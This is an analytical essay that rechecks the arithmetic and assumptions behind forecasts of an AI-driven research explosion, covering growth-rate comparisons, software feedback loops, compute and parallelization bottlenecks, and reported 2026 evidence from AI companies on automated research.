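MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. This ratio compares a 25-fold annual increase, which is growth of 2,400%, with annual growth of 4% in human research effort. The ratio depends on the unit of time. Over a month, the same trends are growth of about 31% and 0.33%, so AI research effort is growing only 94 times faster.

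Continuous growth rates avoid the problem. These are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, and their ratio is the same over any period:

**ln(25) ÷ ln(1.04) = 3.22 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 82**

AI research effort doubles about every two and a half months, while human research effort takes 18 years to double, about 82 times as long. If AI labor instead grows 8-fold a year, human research effort takes 53 times as long to double as AI research effort.

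The choice of method matters more for another Forethought claim, that total research effort would still grow much faster than before even if AI progress slowed 100-fold. The table starts from 25-fold yearly growth in AI labor and shows the growth after various slowdowns.

| Slowdown | Dividing the yearly percentage | Dividing the continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400% | 2,400% |
| 2-fold | 1,200% | 400% |
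| 10-fold | 240% | 38% |
| 100-fold | 24% | 3.3% |

If the continuous rate slowed 100-fold, AI labor would grow more slowly than the number of human researchers does now, and the claim would be false. Dividing the continuous rate is the more natural reading, because each doubling then takes 100 times as long. A weaker claim in MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary holds under either reading. They say AI research effort could grow another millionfold in a decade even if improvements slowed to half their rate. Growth of 400% a year multiplies effort by 5 each year, and by nearly 10 million over ten years.

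How abruptly AI would come to supply most of the total research effort also matters more than the ratio of AI growth to human growth. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research as humans do. At 25-fold growth a year, it would reach parity in about 17 months, and the combined effort of humans and AI would grow 13-fold over the following year. At 8-fold growth a year, it would reach parity in 27 months, and the combined effort would grow 4.5-fold over the following year.

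### Ten-year scenarios

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how far each input could rise and multiply the results, rather than extending 25-fold growth for a decade. They do this for both the coming decade and the decade after AI reaches parity. The last column below shows their totals recalculated with the square-root rule, which takes the square root of the combined training and algorithmic gains before multiplying by inference compute.

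| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Inference compute | AI research effort | With square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next decade, no software feedback loop | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10¹¹ (12-fold a year) | 3 × 10⁷ (6-fold a year) |
| Next decade, with feedback loop | 10⁴ | 10⁹ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁷ (50-fold a year) | 3 × 10¹⁰ (11-fold a year) |
| After parity, conservative | 1 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10⁷ (5-fold a year) | 10⁵ (3-fold a year) |
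| After parity, aggressive | 10³ | 10⁷ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ (25-fold a year) | 10⁹ (8-fold a year) |

The 10,000-fold limit on training compute reflects constraints such as electric power. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that each 10-fold increase in training compute has come with a roughly 5.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Four such increases give an 835-fold gain, which they round up to 1,000. They estimate that a software feedback loop could add another factor of a million. Their text gives the total with a feedback loop as 10¹⁶, but the factors multiply to 10¹⁷, which is the figure in their table.

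The conservative scenario assumes that training compute stops growing, but it is optimistic about algorithms. It has algorithmic efficiency improving 10,000-fold, ten times as much as in the next-decade scenario without a feedback loop. If algorithms improve only alongside larger training runs, as the 5.4-fold rule implies, most of that gain would disappear. Growth in inference compute alone would still increase AI research labor 1,000-fold over the decade, or 2-fold a year.

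In the aggressive scenario, 25-fold growth lasts for the whole decade, but only because parity comes early and a feedback loop takes hold. Without a feedback loop, even MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that growth over the next decade will average about half the current rate. In the current web version of the paper, they also acknowledge that making training runs larger may already bring smaller improvements than it used to, and that the current gains from training models to reason must eventually slow.

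## How much progress the extra labor would buy

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research labor would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Both conclusions depend on how much extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and there is little evidence on that.

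### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century's progress as what technology would gain in 100 years if the number of researchers kept growing 4% a year. With their values for stepping on toes (λ = 0.75) and fishing out (β = 2.4), technology would improve 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold over the century.

Fitting that into a decade means progressing ten times as fast. Because of stepping on toes, research effort has to jump 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5-fold, to reach that pace. Because of fishing out, it then has to grow 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain it:

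**21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620**

This is where Forethought's requirement of at least 600-fold growth comes from. In its conservative scenario, research effort grows 10⁷-fold in the decade after human parity. Forethought calculates that technology would then improve about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress.

Both figures are somewhat optimistic. The figure of 620 is based on the 21.5-fold jump happening on the first day. If research effort grows smoothly instead, the early years contribute little, and the same equation requires about 2,700-fold growth. Solving it for smooth 10⁷-fold growth gives a 33-fold improvement in technology, or about 280 years of progress. The table repeats the calculation for lower growth.

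| Growth in research effort over the decade | Progress if thinking is the only input | Progress if equipment and physical labor stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷-fold (conservative scenario) | 280 years | 170 years |
| 10⁵-fold (the same, with the square-root rule) | 175 years | 100 years |
| 10³-fold (growth in inference compute alone) | 80 years | 45 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the equation leaves out equipment and physical labor, and that some experiments, such as drug trials, are hard to speed up. The last column uses their adjustment, which gives thinking a weight of 70%, roughly labor's share of research spending, and physical inputs 30%. They conclude that 10,000-fold growth in research effort would be enough for a century of progress in a decade. With smooth growth and no new equipment, it would take closer to 100,000-fold growth.

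They also argue that these limits would ease. AI could design far better experiments, reanalyze existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. Abundant thinking would make laboratories more valuable, so investors would build more of them. People could move from research into running experiments until robots took over that work. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could also raise average progress while medicine lagged.

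They acknowledge in a footnote that this last argument is weaker than it looks. A sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, and its later advances then add less to overall productivity.

In another footnote, crediting the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the more serious concession that their case is no longer clear if the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. Their equation instead assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Under the logarithmic assumption, 10⁷ times the effort makes progress only 13 times as fast, even without fishing out. Effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so the total comes to about 70 years of progress.

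### When AI improves its own software

The software feedback loop has precedents. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that better computer chips run better chip design tools. Whether such a loop speeds up depends on the returns to software R&D, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that r could be above 1 for AI software. If so, the AI workforce grows by a larger factor than the research effort that produced it, and each doubling of software comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, full automation still speeds up progress at first, but the pace then declines. For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values imply an r of 0.75 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.3.

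Davidson and Houlden turned this argument into a simulation. They hold compute fixed, so labor can grow only through better software. Leaving out constants that set the units, their equations are:

**change in software per unit of time = R^λ × S^(1−β)**

**R = L^α × C^(1−α)**

**L = S**

S is the level of software, L is thinking labor, C is the compute available for experiments, and R is the research input that labor and compute produce together. The exponent α sets the weight of labor relative to compute. Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives a rule for successive doublings:

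**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)**

Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. In this notation, r = λα ÷ β = 1.2.

Software can't improve forever, so the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling until r reaches zero at the limit. With the median inputs, r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow about a sixth of the way to the limit, after slightly less than two orders of magnitude of improvement.

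### The inputs

The simulation starts when a company deploys ASARA, whose 30 copies per researcher, each 30 times as fast, multiply research labor by 900. Yet Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software progress becomes only 8 times as fast. This fits the exponent λα = 0.3, which is how strongly the pace responds to extra parallel labor:

**900^0.3 ≈ 7.7**

They didn't derive the 8 this way, however. Faster thinking doesn't cause the duplication that extra copies do, so their own formula applies the larger exponent α = 0.5 to speed:

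**30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 15**

Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10- to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8-fold, because they expect weaker AI systems to find the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives. Their full range is 2- to 32-fold. They assume software has recently doubled every three months, so an 8-fold speed-up would mean a doubling every 11 days.

They build their estimate of r in steps.

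| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision research: training efficiency doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to exploit (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

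Only the starting value is based on a direct comparison of research effort with results, and that comparison comes from a different branch of AI. The 2 in the next row is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, the dividing line. Davidson and Houlden allow for a threefold error either way, giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They spread probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which alone gives a 58% chance that r exceeds 1.

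As a check, they also estimate r from efficiency gains alone, ignoring any increase in ability, and get 1 to 2. But this leaves out the last three steps in the table, which together reduce the main estimate by 70%. Applying the same reduction gives 0.3 to 0.6. On these numbers, efficiency gains alone would not make progress accelerate, so the software feedback loop would also require smarter models.

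That makes the conversion of ability into copies especially important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If no number of weaker researchers can match a much better researcher, a gain in ability may be worth far more than Davidson and Houlden's factor of 2, but extra copies would be worth less than their equations assume.

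The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training ASARA takes 10²⁸ FLOP, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching human learning efficiency would be a gain of about four orders of magnitude, which they widen to between two and six. They add another four to ten for improving on the brain, because brains learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to research, and evolution could explore only some designs. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, while the largest measured gain they cite is two orders of magnitude over three years.

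### What the simulation shows

Davidson and Houlden give these probabilities for how much AI progress would fit into a short period:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to growth in compute, but the simulation holds compute fixed. Three years' worth of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, and ten years' worth requires twenty.

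Holding the initial speed-up constant for a year, with no feedback loop, reproduces most of the one-year result. The speed-up would have to be at least 6-fold to deliver three years of progress in that time and at least 20-fold to deliver ten. Davidson and Houlden's range for the speed-up gives those outcomes probabilities of 60% and 17%, almost the same as the full simulation. The match is partly a coincidence, since progress accelerates in some runs and fades in others. The feedback loop matters much more for the four-month results, where a constant speed-up would give probabilities of only 21% and zero.

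Davidson and Houlden call the model a "glorified BOTEC" (back-of-the-envelope calculation) and put little faith in the specific numbers. The model assumes that nobody pauses for safety checks and that extra effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has so far, and it leaves out any radically new approach to AI. It also holds compute constant, which makes the forecast more cautious, since companies would probably keep adding chips. When they modeled a gradual build-up to ASARA, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, though they also used more favorable inputs.

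### Can labor replace compute?

In Davidson and Houlden's equation, labor can replace experiments, and doubling labor helps by the same proportion however scarce compute becomes relative to labor. This is because they assume that the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another, equals 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually caps what any amount of labor can achieve.

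Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the conditions for explosive growth depend on σ. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive whenever λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λα has to exceed β, which is Davidson and Houlden's condition. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

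They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they measured how strongly the companies shifted toward it. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which means labor and compute can easily replace each other.

The baseline treats an operation in 2014 as equivalent to one in 2024, although testing an idea on a frontier model now takes far more operations. Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support, and estimated a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and the software feedback loop soon stalls.

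Neither estimate is conclusive. Whitfill and Wu had data on research spending for only one company in one year, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second estimate is also hard to take literally, because if the number of experiments was constant and extra researchers were useless without more experiments, the companies had no reason to hire as many people as they did.

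Researchers can also learn from experiments much smaller than a frontier training run. In interviews for the *AI 2027* forecast, AI researchers thought that a tenth of the compute would slow them down by only 40%. But that answer is also consistent with a σ somewhat below 1, which would matter far more after a 900-fold increase in labor than it does now.

### Parallel work and the length of a cycle

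Even with enough compute, there may be a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test improvements in sequence. A million AI researchers would likewise need ways to divide the work, avoid duplication and combine their results. Trammell calls these methods parallelization technology.

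If parallelization technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual models still hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If it improves very slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate, even if r is above 1.

AI workers can share code and experiment logs instantly, and new copies need no training period. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and recording when additional agents stop helping. Almost nobody has studied this, so forecasts that involve millions of AI researchers extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

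Ord, who calls such models a "labour explosion", focuses on how long one improvement takes to help produce the next. Developers have to design, train and deploy each new system, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. The standard equations treat it as zero. He proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date (a singularity) only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. If each cycle takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into twice the length of the first. If no cycle can be shorter than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and progress stays finite however large each improvement is.

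Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Growth would then speed up while cycles shortened, settle into a fast exponential and finally level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the length of the development cycle becomes a limit once research is fast enough.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent on AI efficiency in the growth equation, 1 + λ − β. The two versions of r cross 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, and λα in place of λ to allow for fixed compute, Ord's r is 1.05 and Forethought's is 1.2.

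This criticism applies mainly to the most extreme forecasts. Davidson and Houlden's simulation has a ceiling, so it never reaches infinity, and fitting three years of progress into one doesn't require near-instant cycles. They also tested a version in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, and the results barely changed. But in that version, training runs can keep getting shorter as progress accelerates. Training runs probably have a minimum length, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and that limit would make the four-month results less likely.

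### Feedback beyond software

Holding compute fixed also leaves out feedback loops that could speed up progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive, as when better chips help software research. It also includes an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if all these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A software loop too weak to accelerate alone could therefore still contribute to explosive growth.

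In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Ord's theorem applies here too, so the date is better read as the point by which the model must have broken down than as a forecast of infinite output. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, so the result depends heavily on the speed of automation outside software. A software improvement can spread within days, but building a chip factory takes years.

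### Effects at AI companies so far

AI companies have begun to publish evidence on how much AI speeds up their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how its researchers use AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of the share of assignments that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
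|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says humans remain central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

These figures show rapid automation, but they don't measure how much faster research is going. If agents did 46% of all research work, people could concentrate on the other 54% and get through about 1.85 times as much. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3, software progress would be only about 20% faster, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

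Google DeepMind's results are consistent with this. In October 2026, it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate.

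The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the process runs on its own.

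The two accounts may not conflict, since the interview covers later models and AI can help a company release products faster without making each one a bigger advance. The four models also offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they weren't four successive generations. The capability index is better evidence of whether AI progress has accelerated than the release schedule is, and as of October it showed no acceleration.
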